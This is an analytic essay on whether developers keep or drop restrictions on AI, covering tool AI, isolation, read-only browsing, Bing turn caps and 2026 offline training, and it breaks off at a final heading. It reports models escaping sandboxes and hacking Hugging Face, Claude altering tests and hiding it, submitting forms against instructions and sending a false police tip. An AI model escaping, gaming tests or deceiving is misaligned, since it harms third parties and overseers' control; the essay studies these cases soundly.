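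The inequality is true, but it is equally true of any restriction. An accountant with the power to empty the company's bank account can do everything an accountant without it can, and can choose not to use it. Companies still require a second signature on large payments because a real accountant, unlike the best possible one, might misuse that power.

A buyer gets whatever behaviour training happened to produce. Suppose a tool's advice is worth 10 each time, and an agent that acts on the same advice directly is worth 15. But one time in a hundred the agent acts when it should have held back, and loses 1,000. The best behaviour open to the agent is still worth 15, but its average is 0.99 × 15 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 4.85, less than half of the tool's.

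Gwern states one relevant condition, that the agent has enough data to learn to stop acting where action doesn't help. That condition is hard to meet for rare disasters, because they are rare in the data too. Gwern uses a similar point against tools elsewhere in the essay. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a model trained only on records of expert behaviour has no examples of them and may go badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. An agent can learn about these mistakes by making them, but it needs somewhere harmless to do so. A Go program can lose a million games against itself without harming anyone, but a program that makes payments for a bank can't learn this way on real customers' accounts.

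The proof supports the argument's first premise, that the restriction makes a system less useful. It shows that taking away the power to act can never improve the best result a system could achieve. But it can't show whether the restriction improves the typical result.

### Whether agency makes a system smarter

Gwern argues that a system which chooses what to look at, how long to think, which data to learn from and which outside resources to use will become better at answering questions, as well as at acting. This intelligence half of the argument is meant to rule out a reply that the economic half leaves open to defenders of tools, which is that a tool gives equally good advice and society should accept some delay.

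The gain from choosing one's own data can be very large. The standard illustration is a learner finding the boundary on a line that separates points with one label from points with another. If it receives labels for random points, it needs on the order of 1/ε of them to reach an error of ε. If it can choose the points, it can request the label of the midpoint of the remaining interval and halve that interval each time, so it needs only about log₂(1/ε) labels. For an error of one in a thousand, that is roughly ten labels instead of a thousand. Real problems are messier, and the savings are usually smaller.

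AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, shows a similar gain from practice. It first learned to predict human players' moves. According to Gwern, playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman strength, because it could explore positions that never came up in the human games. Gwern also cites YouTube, which used a system that predicted the next video a user would watch. YouTube replaced it with one trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and the lead researcher called the change "the largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years".

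These examples count against a different restriction from the one Karnofsky proposed. AlphaGo's practice games affected nothing outside the computer, and its developers could have trained it the same way and then sold a program that displays the best move for a human to play. Nobody wanted to forbid "actions" like paying more attention to one part of an image or thinking longer about a hard question. So the intelligence half is a strong argument against forbidding trial and error in training, but a much weaker one against limiting the finished product to advice.

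The argument does have some force against the finished product, because some questions can't be answered well without doing something first. A system that can run code and search the web will find errors that one working from memory will miss. Karnofsky partly allowed for this by letting a tool take a fixed set of simple, safe actions to collect data. Whether a longer list of actions would make the tool an agent is a matter of degree, as it was for Chan and colleagues.

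In a footnote, Gwern suggests that Google Maps is a "secret agent", because Google presumably tests versions of it on users to increase usage, drivers follow its directions, and the resulting traffic feeds back into its data. This is a reasonable worry about Google Maps. But if a program is an agent whenever people act on its advice and its maker learns from the results, then hardly any successful product is a tool, and the prediction that tools will become agents could never be proven wrong. The prediction is testable only if we keep Karnofsky's distinction, which depends on who carries out the action.

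The computer scientist Boaz Barak has replied to Gwern that tools and agents specialize rather than compete. He accepts that developers will build useful agents. But he argues that most of the intelligence of a system like GPT-3.5 comes from predicting text, which used about 99.9% of the computation, and that a thin layer of extra training turns this predictor into a chatbot or an agent. Predicting text is an efficient way to learn because the system is corrected after every word, while a system that learns by acting has to wait for the outcome. This described the models of 2023 well, but developers have since spent far more on reinforcement learning, so the layer is no longer so thin. His argument also offers limited reassurance, because if a thin layer is enough to turn a predictor into an agent, developers can remove the restriction with little extra training.

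Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, wants to show that a system can be very intelligent without being an agent. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given statement is true. Neither has a goal to pursue in the world. The system could help researchers, and it could also monitor agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high. In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. At that point it was a research programme, and companies could not buy it as an alternative to an agent. Using it to monitor agents also assumes that other people will keep building them.

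### Pushes that don't come from users

Writers have suggested other reasons, besides usefulness pressure, why tools might turn into agents, and the evidence for one isn't evidence for the others.

Stuart Armstrong's post *Tools want to become agents* has a similar title to Gwern's but makes a different argument. Someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be smarter than anyone who will carry out the plan. So for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and the smarter the AI, the better this plan becomes. The plan needn't be explicit about this. It might be complicated and have this as a side effect, or it might lead people to consult the AI constantly and always follow its advice.

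In the comments, one reader proposed instructing the tool to complete a finite task and stop. The reply was that a tool which suggests a plan and then stops can still suggest a plan that turns it into an agent. That is right, but someone has to accept the plan. If the user reads it, sees that an agent would do the job better and agrees, this is still usefulness pressure, except that the AI has pointed out the benefit. If the plan hides what it will do, the restriction fails because the user was deceived, and no one has weighed whether an agent would be more useful. A law that bound every competitor equally wouldn't prevent that deception.

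*If Anyone Builds It* cites an incident in which OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The testers had already given o1 a task to carry out by taking actions, so this wasn't a case of an adviser turning itself into an agent, though it may look like one. Its behavior was still a serious problem, because it went beyond what the testers had intended an agent to do.

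Karnofsky came to believe that the way AI is developed might also push toward agents. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he now took the risks of advanced AI much more seriously, and he gave details in a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Having learned more about reinforcement learning, he thought that an effective agent might be much easier and quicker to build than an effective tool. He had also expected AI researchers to use his distinction between tools and agents to answer the institute's fears, and was struck that he never saw one do so. He still held to the tool idea but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible. In this version of the argument, developers end up with agents if their methods produce them, so the usefulness of the finished product hardly matters.

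Joe Carlsmith brings several of these reasons together in his 2022 report on whether power-seeking AI threatens humanity's survival. He expects incentives to build systems that plan and act because such systems are useful, because the most efficient ways to develop AI may produce them, and because planning may emerge by itself as systems grow more sophisticated. He put the probability of strong incentives to build them at 80%, assuming they become feasible by 2070. His definition also requires that the system understand its own situation in the world, so the figure would presumably be higher for agents in the plain sense used here. Even so, his estimate leaves a 20% chance that the incentives won't be strong, which is too high to call them inevitable.

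Eric Drexler gives a reason for that doubt in his 2019 report on "comprehensive AI services". He argues that an economy can get everything it wants from AI by combining many services with limited tasks, without needing a single system with broad goals. Gwern lists the report among further reading and summarizes it as the view that narrow tools will win out economically despite the benefits of agency. But many of Drexler's services would act, which makes them agents in the sense used here. For example, a service that drives a car to an address is an agent, although its task ends when the car arrives. Drexler's reply to the argument is mainly about how long and how open-ended an agent's tasks will be, and he could be right about that even if AI systems that only give advice disappeared.

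### What developers and buyers did

The chatbots of 2022 and early 2023 were tools. They answered questions, and the user decided what to do with the answers. Tallinn had predicted in 2011 that such an adviser would be unstable, because anyone could add a simple "master" program that kept asking it for the next step and carried out the answers. In spring 2023 programmers did this with AutoGPT, free software that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 model in a loop to work toward a goal. AutoGPT attracted much attention but often got stuck. Converting a tool into an agent was as easy as Tallinn expected, but the agent was "considerably worse" than a person using the chatbot, and most people kept using the chatbot.

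Reinforcement learning changed that. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by this method to reason at length before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published results for a model trained with reinforcement learning without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. During training, the model's score on problems from a 2024 American mathematics contest for school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it learned to spend more time reasoning. These results strongly support Gwern's claim that systems learn better from their own attempts and benefit from deciding how long to think. But a program can check the answers to contest problems, and progress is harder to measure on problems whose answers nobody can easily check. The model was also still a tool, since it took in a question and produced text.

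Agent products followed within months. OpenAI released Operator, which uses a web browser on the user's behalf, in January 2025, and Anthropic released the coding agent Claude Code in February. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the shift to users who want agents and investors who are excited about them. They quote a January 2025 blog post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. They also mention Microsoft's developer conference, whose theme was "the age of AI agents", and a Google prototype that can do similar tasks on its own after a user shows it one. Companies say such things to sell products, so the quotations are better evidence of what developers were trying to build than of what customers did with it.

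The agents had obvious faults. According to Anthropic's own documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, quoted in *If Anyone Builds It*, the model occasionally returned the values needed to pass a test instead of solving the problem, or altered the test, when it worked as a coding agent. Some users complained that it hid this. People used it anyway, which is consistent with Gwern's qualifier if the agent was only somewhat worse than careful work by hand. Another reason may be that programmers can run the code and discard it, so most failures do little harm.

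Mitchell and colleagues reported that agents were in use at scale by 2026. Their abilities had grown too. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later found that its method had inflated the figures for recent models by up to about 20%, which is small compared with a sixtyfold increase. These tests of ability don't measure how often people let models work unsupervised.

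The spread of agents therefore supports the conclusion of the economic half of Gwern's argument better than its mechanism. Once agents worked reasonably well, developers rushed to sell them and many customers wanted them. But the bottleneck calculation predicts that people will drop human review, and participants in the 2026 interview study of trustworthy systems still described a human in the loop as the default. (The reviewer may not still be paying attention, though, as in the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe.) The intelligence half was right about training, but training helped agents spread mainly by making them good enough to buy, and it improved the tools too.

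### Whether anyone had adopted the restriction

The leading developers never adopted a rule of building only tools, so this history doesn't show them giving in to pressure to drop a restriction. Karnofsky described tools as what programmers would build by default. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines the company's goal as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Its early chatbots gave only advice because they weren't yet good at anything else.

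The history is still good evidence that restricting AI to tools would make it substantially less useful, and that developers able to avoid that loss would gain by doing so. We can learn very little from it about the hazard rate of such a restriction once imposed, because the limit in this history had no start date and nobody had to break a promise or change a law to end it. It may also be easier to defend a limit that people have already organized their work around than to introduce one while developers are rushing to build agents.

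The closest thing to a real case is LawZero, which committed at its launch in 2025 to building AI without agency. If it starts to sell agents, that will count as dropping a restriction. Keeping the commitment would be weaker evidence against the argument than it appears, because a nonprofit funded by donations doesn't lose customers to faster rivals.

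## Internet access and conversation limits in released chatbots

As with tool AI, it is hard to find a developer who adopted isolation, the other standard example in this debate. Developers did, however, set narrower limits on what their chatbots could do online and how long people could talk to them. Two of these limits have histories with known dates.

### Safe but useless

Yudkowsky and Soares argue against isolation in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, another page of their book's online supplement. They recall that about fifteen years ago, skeptics said nobody would be dumb enough to give an advanced AI much freedom, and that it would communicate only with a few trained gatekeepers. They replied that burying the computers in a dozen metres of concrete would make the AI "safe, but useless". It could not cure cancer or invent anything for us, because handing over an invention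 already affects the world. They conclude that people will not keep advanced AI sealed in, since they build it to get such results.

The idea is older than the book. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers imagined confining AIs to a simulated world from which no information leaks. He noted that this would be pointless, because we would have to observe the simulation to benefit from it, and what we saw could then affect us. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom treated confinement more as a matter of degree. An AI that can only answer yes or no has fewer ways to do harm than one that writes essays, but it is also less useful.

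The buried computer example shows that total isolation removes all of an AI's usefulness, but it doesn't show how much a partial limit removes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant's usefulness is 100 if it can do anything on the web, 90 if it can read pages but not fill in forms, 50 if it is offline and people can only read its answers, and 0 if it is buried under concrete. Forbidding forms removes only 10, which a cautious developer might well accept. For an assistant that books travel, the usefulness of the read-only version might be just 15, so the same ban would remove 85. Both assistants are useless under concrete, so the argument from total isolation can't show which one a ban on forms would affect more.

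Yudkowsky and Soares make another argument that does apply to partial limits. They say an AI can use any channel for harm if it can use it for good. If the AI may talk only to one person, Alice, and she builds what it designs without fully understanding it, the AI can act through her. Yudkowsky also says that he once played the AI in a private chat and persuaded the person playing the gatekeeper to let him out, even though this cost the gatekeeper $20. But this argument is about whether confining an AI would work, and the question here is whether people would keep it confined. The argument also assumes an AI that can design things no human understands. The chatbots of 2023 were far from that, so a narrow channel could still make them safer.

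The two authors argue from both choice and selection that people would not keep an AI in a box. Companies choose to connect their AIs because those that can read your email and search the web make more money. If one company refused, the two authors write, control of the future would go to an AI from a more reckless company. They conclude that labs are "making every effort to hook their AIs to the internet".

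### From reading pages to filling in forms

OpenAI gave a language model a web browser in December 2021, almost a year before it released ChatGPT. The system, WebGPT, was a version of GPT-3 trained to answer questions by looking things up. The paper *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) lists every command the model could use. It could search Bing, follow a link, find or quote text on a page, scroll, go back or stop browsing. The software ignored anything else the model wrote while browsing, so the model could not log in, post a comment or submit a form.

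The researchers imposed this limit because, with access to forms, the model could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. If it happened to do this, training would probably reinforce the behavior. They considered the risk from WebGPT itself very low. But they thought the burden of proof for giving a model web access should rise as models become more capable, even for access during training, which WebGPT had.

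OpenAI said it added the browser to improve factual accuracy, because GPT-3 tended to make things up when a question required obscure knowledge. The tests suggest that being offline made the model less useful. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-3 avoided many falsehoods only by declining to answer. With one prompt, it replied that it had no comment to 49% of the questions. WebGPT almost always tried to answer, and 75% of its answers were true, though it sometimes quoted unreliable websites. By contrast, the ban on forms barely reduced WebGPT's usefulness, since answering a question rarely requires one.

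WebGPT remained a research prototype, and ChatGPT couldn't look anything up when OpenAI released it in November 2022. Microsoft offered the public a chatbot that could search the web before OpenAI did. It launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023, promising better search and more complete answers (Microsoft, 2023). The chatbot drew on web search results for its replies. In an account of its safety work that April, Microsoft (2023) called a reply "grounded" if sources such as these results supported its statements.

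OpenAI followed on 23 March with plugins for ChatGPT. It wrote in its launch post, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), that users had been asking for them since ChatGPT came out. The browsing plugin could still only read websites. It was limited to GET requests, which browsers use to fetch pages and which are not supposed to change anything on the website. OpenAI excluded "transactional" operations, such as submitting forms, because they created more opportunities for security and safety problems.

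On the same day, however, OpenAI introduced plugins from a dozen other companies, including Expedia and Instacart, and mentioned booking flights and ordering food as possible uses. So the read-only rule applied to OpenAI's browser but not to everything ChatGPT could do. Testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and get around safety restrictions. OpenAI responded by restricting risky behavior and admitting users gradually from a waiting list.

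Besides the browser, OpenAI hosted one other plugin itself, a code interpreter that let ChatGPT write and run code but gave that code no internet access. OpenAI acknowledged that this made the plugin less useful and called it "the right initial tradeoff", which suggests that it expected to relax the rule later. But the rule still held in ChatGPT in 2025, a year after OpenAI had retired plugins. Codex, a coding agent that OpenAI launched in May 2025, also had no internet access while it worked, but OpenAI let users turn it on eighteen days later. Programmers constantly need to download software packages, so the rule hindered them more than it hindered someone who wanted a chart from a spreadsheet.

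OpenAI also took web access away once. It had extended browsing to all paying ChatGPT users in May 2023, but users could get the full text of a page by asking for it, including articles behind a paywall. OpenAI switched the feature off on 3 July, saying it wanted to do right by content owners. When it restored browsing on 27 September, it pointed out that websites could now identify ChatGPT's browser and block it, although it had already described both measures in March. Publishers' complaints, or the prospect of them, were evidently enough to make OpenAI withdraw a popular feature for 86 days. But the danger was to publishers' income, which has little to do with the dangers that isolation is supposed to prevent.

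Developers dropped the ban on filling in forms when they began selling agents that operate a browser. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of computer use, which lets its Claude model look at screenshots, move the cursor, click and type. Anthropic reasoned that much work happens on computers, and that it was better to discover safety problems while models were still fairly weak. Nakano and colleagues had also assumed that the danger grows with capability, but concluded that developers should demand more proof of safety for more capable models. The two positions are compatible only if a developer is willing to remove access when a stronger model fails to meet the higher standard.

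OpenAI released Operator in January 2025. It could fill in forms and place orders, actions OpenAI had excluded from ChatGPT's browser 22 months earlier. Instead of banning these actions, OpenAI had Operator prompt the user to confirm important steps, such as sending an email or completing a purchase, and hand over control when a site required a password or payment details.

### What counts as dropping a limit here

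No leading developer had adopted isolation for its released models, so there was no such limit to abandon. The history in the supplement does show that skeptics were wrong to expect developers to keep their AIs isolated. But it doesn't show how long isolation would last if a company or government imposed it.

The read-only rule is better evidence, because OpenAI set it, gave a safety reason for it and later made an exception to it. OpenAI applied the rule to WebGPT in December 2021 and to ChatGPT in March 2023, then used confirmation requests instead for its browser agents in January 2025. Under the scoring rule, the read-only rule therefore counts as "replaced" for those agents. Confirmation requests hinder users less but also protect them less. A browser that can't submit forms can't place a wrong order, whereas a confirmation request helps only if the agent recognizes that a step is important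 and the user reads the request before agreeing. Given the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe, this replacement is closer to a weakening.

OpenAI had named booking flights and ordering food as attractive uses almost two years before Operator, which is separate evidence of usefulness pressure. The read-only rule hardly reduced the model's usefulness while people wanted answers from it, but the same rule reduced it much more once they wanted it to do their shopping. Evidence that a limit barely reduces usefulness today is therefore a poor guide to how long the limit will last if developers are about to sell the same model for a different purpose.

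### The caps on Bing conversations

Microsoft's limit on the length of Bing conversations is easier to follow, because the company kept changing two published numbers. There was no cap at launch, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023). Within days, users were posting rude or plainly wrong replies from the chatbot. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, published a two-hour conversation in which it declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a look back at the first week, Microsoft conceded that the model sometimes copied its questioner's tone in ways the company had not intended, and said that much of the trouble occurred in sessions of 15 or more questions.

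On 17 February, ten days after launch, Microsoft limited Bing Chat users to 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its reply. Microsoft said that very long sessions "can confuse the underlying chat model". OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) linked the change to journalists and researchers who had got the chatbot to become "emotional" or to reveal internal information.

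Microsoft also reported that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The cap therefore had little effect on most people but considerably affected a minority, who complained. Microsoft raised the cap the following Tuesday, a date that Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* confirms. It wrote that many users wanted longer chats and that it intended to go further.

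| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 |
| 7 March | 8 | 120 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 14 March | 15 | 150 |
| 28 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

The last three steps appear in Microsoft's release notes for mid-March, late March and June. For some of the smaller steps, the best record is a tweet from Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the division responsible for Bing. Neowin reported these changes in *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023), *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023) and *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* (2023).

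Microsoft raised both caps sixfold in 104 days. It quadrupled the cap per conversation in the first 39 days, then waited 65 days before raising it by another 50%. Usefulness pressure could explain the slowdown, because each increase left fewer people with a reason to complain. If a question and its reply count as two messages, a conversation of 50 messages is 25 turns long, so a cap of 30 turns would have cut short fewer than about 1% of the conversations people were having before the caps.

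Microsoft gave another reason for the increases besides the complaints. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft executive whom Digital Trends (2023) quoted on 8 March, wrote that engineers were making steady progress with quality, "giving us confidence to expand the testing". According to the mid-March release notes, the chatbot could now take in more context in its "Creative" setting, which allowed longer conversations. If the model had stopped getting confused, raising the cap did not sacrifice safety. By 28 March the cap was 20 turns, well into the range that Microsoft had blamed for the trouble in February. Either the engineers had fixed most of the problem in six weeks, or the company had decided to tolerate it.

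Computing costs are a more likely explanation for the daily cap than confusion in long conversations, since a user who reached the limit for one conversation could clear the context and start another. At five of the nine steps, the daily cap was exactly ten times the cap per conversation, so a user could still have ten full-length chats a day. Search Engine Land's *Bing Chat increases chat turns* predicted that the limits would eventually go away, and suggested that Microsoft was expanding slowly because such systems are expensive to run. The daily cap may therefore have been partly a way to ration servers, in which case its removal is weak evidence about safety limits.

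Microsoft had renamed the chatbot Copilot by the time it removed the caps. In January 2024 it lifted the 300-turn daily limit on the free version, as MSPoweruser's *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit* (2024) reported. On 2 April, Microsoft (2024) announced that it was removing both the daily limit and the limit on conversation length for business customers with a Copilot licence, and gave them priority access to a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo. Less than fourteen months after first imposing the cap, Microsoft had promised conversations of any length to the customers who paid the most.

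The cap per conversation counts as "weakened" after four days for everyone using the Bing preview, and as "dropped" after about thirteen months for licensed business customers. Users' requests for longer chats are independent evidence of usefulness pressure, so the case supports the tendency reading. It also shows that bad publicity can produce a new restriction, even when a company is racing a competitor, as Microsoft was with Google, and is eager to promote the product it restricts. How far the later increases count as a defeat depends on how often long conversations still went wrong in the spring of 2023, and Microsoft's announcements of the increases give no figures for that.

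## Training and testing without the internet since October 2026

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations, the tests it runs on its own models. On 23 October, its competitor OpenAI described in *Securing our frontier model training environment* how it now trains its most capable models offline, on a stored copy of the web. No law required either company to make these changes, and both had been selling agents that work online. Yudkowsky and Soares had concluded that developers would not keep advanced AI isolated.

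### From the Hugging Face break-in to the October decisions

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing a group of models in a sandbox, a software environment closed off from other systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had left out the usual safeguards because it expected the models to stay inside. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) mentions four more services, which OpenAI had not named. By METR's count, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test joined the attack.

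OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. That run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to a later company post, *Path to Astra*.

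OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the tests ran in an outside partner's environment, where someone had left the internet connection open by mistake, so the models didn't need to break out of anything.

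On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training got out of its offline environment and reached a chatbot on the web. OpenAI paused frontier training and resumed it on 1 October, according to a company statement that ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*, relaying a Channel NewsAsia report, dates the incident to 2 September, but OpenAI's own date is more reliable and fits the eleven-day pause that Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* describes.

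OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship model. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave it as an example of a model the company was holding back.

Anthropic had extended its search beyond hacking tests and found more cases, which it considered much less serious. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form despite an instruction to stop before that step. In 2021, OpenAI's researchers had kept WebGPT from submitting forms, when they thought the risk from that model was very low. In another of Anthropic's tests, a model sent a police force a tip with invented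 information, a false report of a murder in Philadelphia according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts internet access for internal AI agent tests*. Nobody acted on the tip because it was marked as spam.

Both limits predate the October announcements. Anthropic had made "no internet access" the default for hacking tests by 31 August, and in October it extended this to all internal evaluations. OpenAI's statement implies that it had taken its frontier models offline before 20 September, since the model that escaped that day escaped from the offline environment. Each company responded to failures by widening or tightening its limit, whereas usefulness pressure alone would have pushed it to abandon a limit that was expensive and had failed.

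### The bill for going offline

The August and September pauses together held up at least part of OpenAI's frontier training for about 25 days. In August OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and engineers had still not moved many research jobs to safer environments. But Fortune noted that work on products for customers continued during the August pause. That pause was easier to bear because it delayed future products without interrupting sales of existing ones.

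OpenAI also had to build the offline environment and make sure it was secure. It had teams of its own models attack the environment and report weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming. OpenAI has reserved substantial computing power to continue red-teaming, and Clubic reports that the company now requires it before every frontier training run.

Anthropic paused hacking tests by outside partners, briefly paused its own, and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. In October it abandoned some public evaluations and moved others offline. A developer that stops running a public test loses a way to compare its model with its rivals' models.

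Other large uses of resources in 2026 shouldn't be counted as part of the burden of isolation. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring its models took about 20% as much computing power as the models themselves. It would still need to monitor them if it reconnected them to the internet, and the need would probably be greater. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features, but this effort began in April, before the Hugging Face break-in. The effort is evidence that Anthropic will give up product development for security, but it doesn't measure the burden of isolation.

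Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the highest estimate of the overhead in an October interview with Fortune. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* quotes him as saying that researchers would practically have to move into the data centres, wherever in the world those are, which he called a huge overhead. He doubted that the security gain would justify such a "tax" on a company that acted alone, but he gave no figure for the overhead or the gain.

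Adler's estimate was for a stricter limit than the one OpenAI adopted. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* explains that he meant air-gapping, in which a company physically separates its data centres from the internet. At OpenAI, only the models are offline, and researchers still direct their experiments remotely. His estimate therefore helps to explain why OpenAI chose a milder form of isolation, but it would exaggerate the burden OpenAI accepted.

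In September an anonymous OpenAI security engineer had also warned that a developer can't simply disconnect its models from the internet. The engineer wrote that training runs need many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers constantly create and change the environments, but still thought the problem could be solved. The warning is useful evidence of how much work this takes because the engineer had to do that work and was writing before OpenAI's announcement.

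### A stored web as a substitute

Most of these burdens came from the switch itself. OpenAI has already lost the 25 days and built the offline web, and reconnecting its models wouldn't recover the time or the work. Only the continuing burdens, such as maintaining the stored pages and testing the barriers, still give it a reason to drop the limit. The largest of these could be worse training, if models learn less from a copy of the web than from the web itself.

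How much models lose by training without the internet depends on what they are learning. OpenAI's *Offline web search in ChatGPT* describes the drawbacks of a similar substitute for the live web that OpenAI offers its customers. ChatGPT can use a page only if OpenAI has a copy, and the copy may be out of date. That would be a serious problem for someone checking today's share prices, but a model learning to search can practise on a page from last month nearly as well as on one from this morning. Learning to book a flight is harder to arrange offline because a stored page can't take a booking. The developer has to build an imitation of the airline's website, and the model may pick up habits that don't work on the real one.

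Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI says its models don't need the live internet for training or for most evaluation. UNN, citing TechCrunch, cautions that nobody yet knows how well this method works compared with training on the open internet. OpenAI has an interest in presenting the loss from cutting off access as small, but it also has the best information, and its own models will be worse if it is wrong.

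The idea of a stored web wasn't new. In March 2025 someone asked on the forum LessWrong *How much do frontier LLMs code and browse while in training*. The writer already knew that developers could host web pages offline for this purpose, but wasn't sure whether all of them did or some just connected their models to a browser. So the existence of a substitute can't by itself explain why OpenAI and Anthropic acted when they did; the break-ins gave them a reason to pay for it.

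A substitute can reduce the loss of usefulness that a restriction causes, which the usefulness argument usually treats as fixed. A burdensome restriction gives a developer an incentive to drop it, but also to find a way to do the same work within it. In the relationship h = h₀·exp(bx), where h is the hazard rate and x the loss of usefulness, a substitute reduces x. Suppose that h₀ is 0.05 per year, b is 0.5, and isolation without a stored web has an x of 6. The hazard rate is then about 1.0, and half of such restrictions would be gone in a little over eight months. If a stored web reduces x to 2, the rate falls to about 0.14 and half would last more than five years. The numbers are invented, but they show that a good substitute can make a restriction last much longer even if the developer's principles don't change.

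This also means OpenAI's limit could last for years without contradicting the statistical reading, which predicts that restrictions that only slightly reduce usefulness will be dropped late. A restriction counts against that reading only if it lasts while it still greatly reduces usefulness.

### What remains connected, and until when

After the July break-in, OpenAI reduced the connections its models might use to reach the internet, but kept some for recording measurements, storing logs and checking users' identities. The red-teaming models found weaknesses in almost all of these services, and OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses and tightened its network rules. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that complete isolation wasn't feasible because some monitoring and testing need outside connections. By 18 November OpenAI was describing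 barriers that cut off the entire training cluster from the internet, though it also warned against relying on sandboxes alone.

The agents that customers use are still online, as are those that do practical work for the companies' own staff. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) points out that Anthropic's problems arose in both tests and internal use, while the internet cutoff applies only to internal evaluations. Anthropic does plan to move its internal agents to central systems with stronger isolation and to check them more often.

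Two reasons could plausibly explain why the companies applied the limit only to training and testing. OpenAI says models in development may not have completed their safety training, which makes them more dangerous than released ones. Anthropic likewise ran hacking tests on models without their usual safeguards. But isolation is also least disruptive during training and testing, because no customer is waiting for an answer from the live web. Both reasons favour restricting training and testing, so the limit's scope can't show which the companies cared about more.

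Both companies describe their limits as temporary, but the conditions for ending them are vague. Anthropic's limit will last until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to The Tribune, or until it is confident that it can control and track its agents, according to UA.News. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) uses the word "guarantee", which is a far higher standard than confidence. OpenAI's limit will last until its safeguards are adequate, but Campbell does not define what would, in OpenAI's words, "justify broader internet access". Each company decides when to lift its own limit, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees OpenAI's safety decisions.

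In August OpenAI told its staff to pause a model if they couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm. During the September incident, according to Clubic, the highest-priority alert went out within twelve minutes and a reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later, but the model continued for nearly two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI could set a more precise condition by promising to restore internet access only after its staff had stopped every escape within 30 minutes in a long series of surprise drills. Outsiders could then check whether it had kept the promise.

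By the scoring rule, the two cases look like this:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What is offline | all internal evaluations | frontier training |
| In force since | 9 October 2026, earlier for hacking tests | 20 September 2026 at the latest |
| In force at least until | 12 October 2026 | 18 November 2026 |
| Still online | released products, agents that staff use | released products, agents that staff use |
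| Outcome so far | kept | kept |

"Brought back" would be the wrong label, because neither company had previously adopted isolation on this scale and then dropped it.

### Whether this is a counterexample

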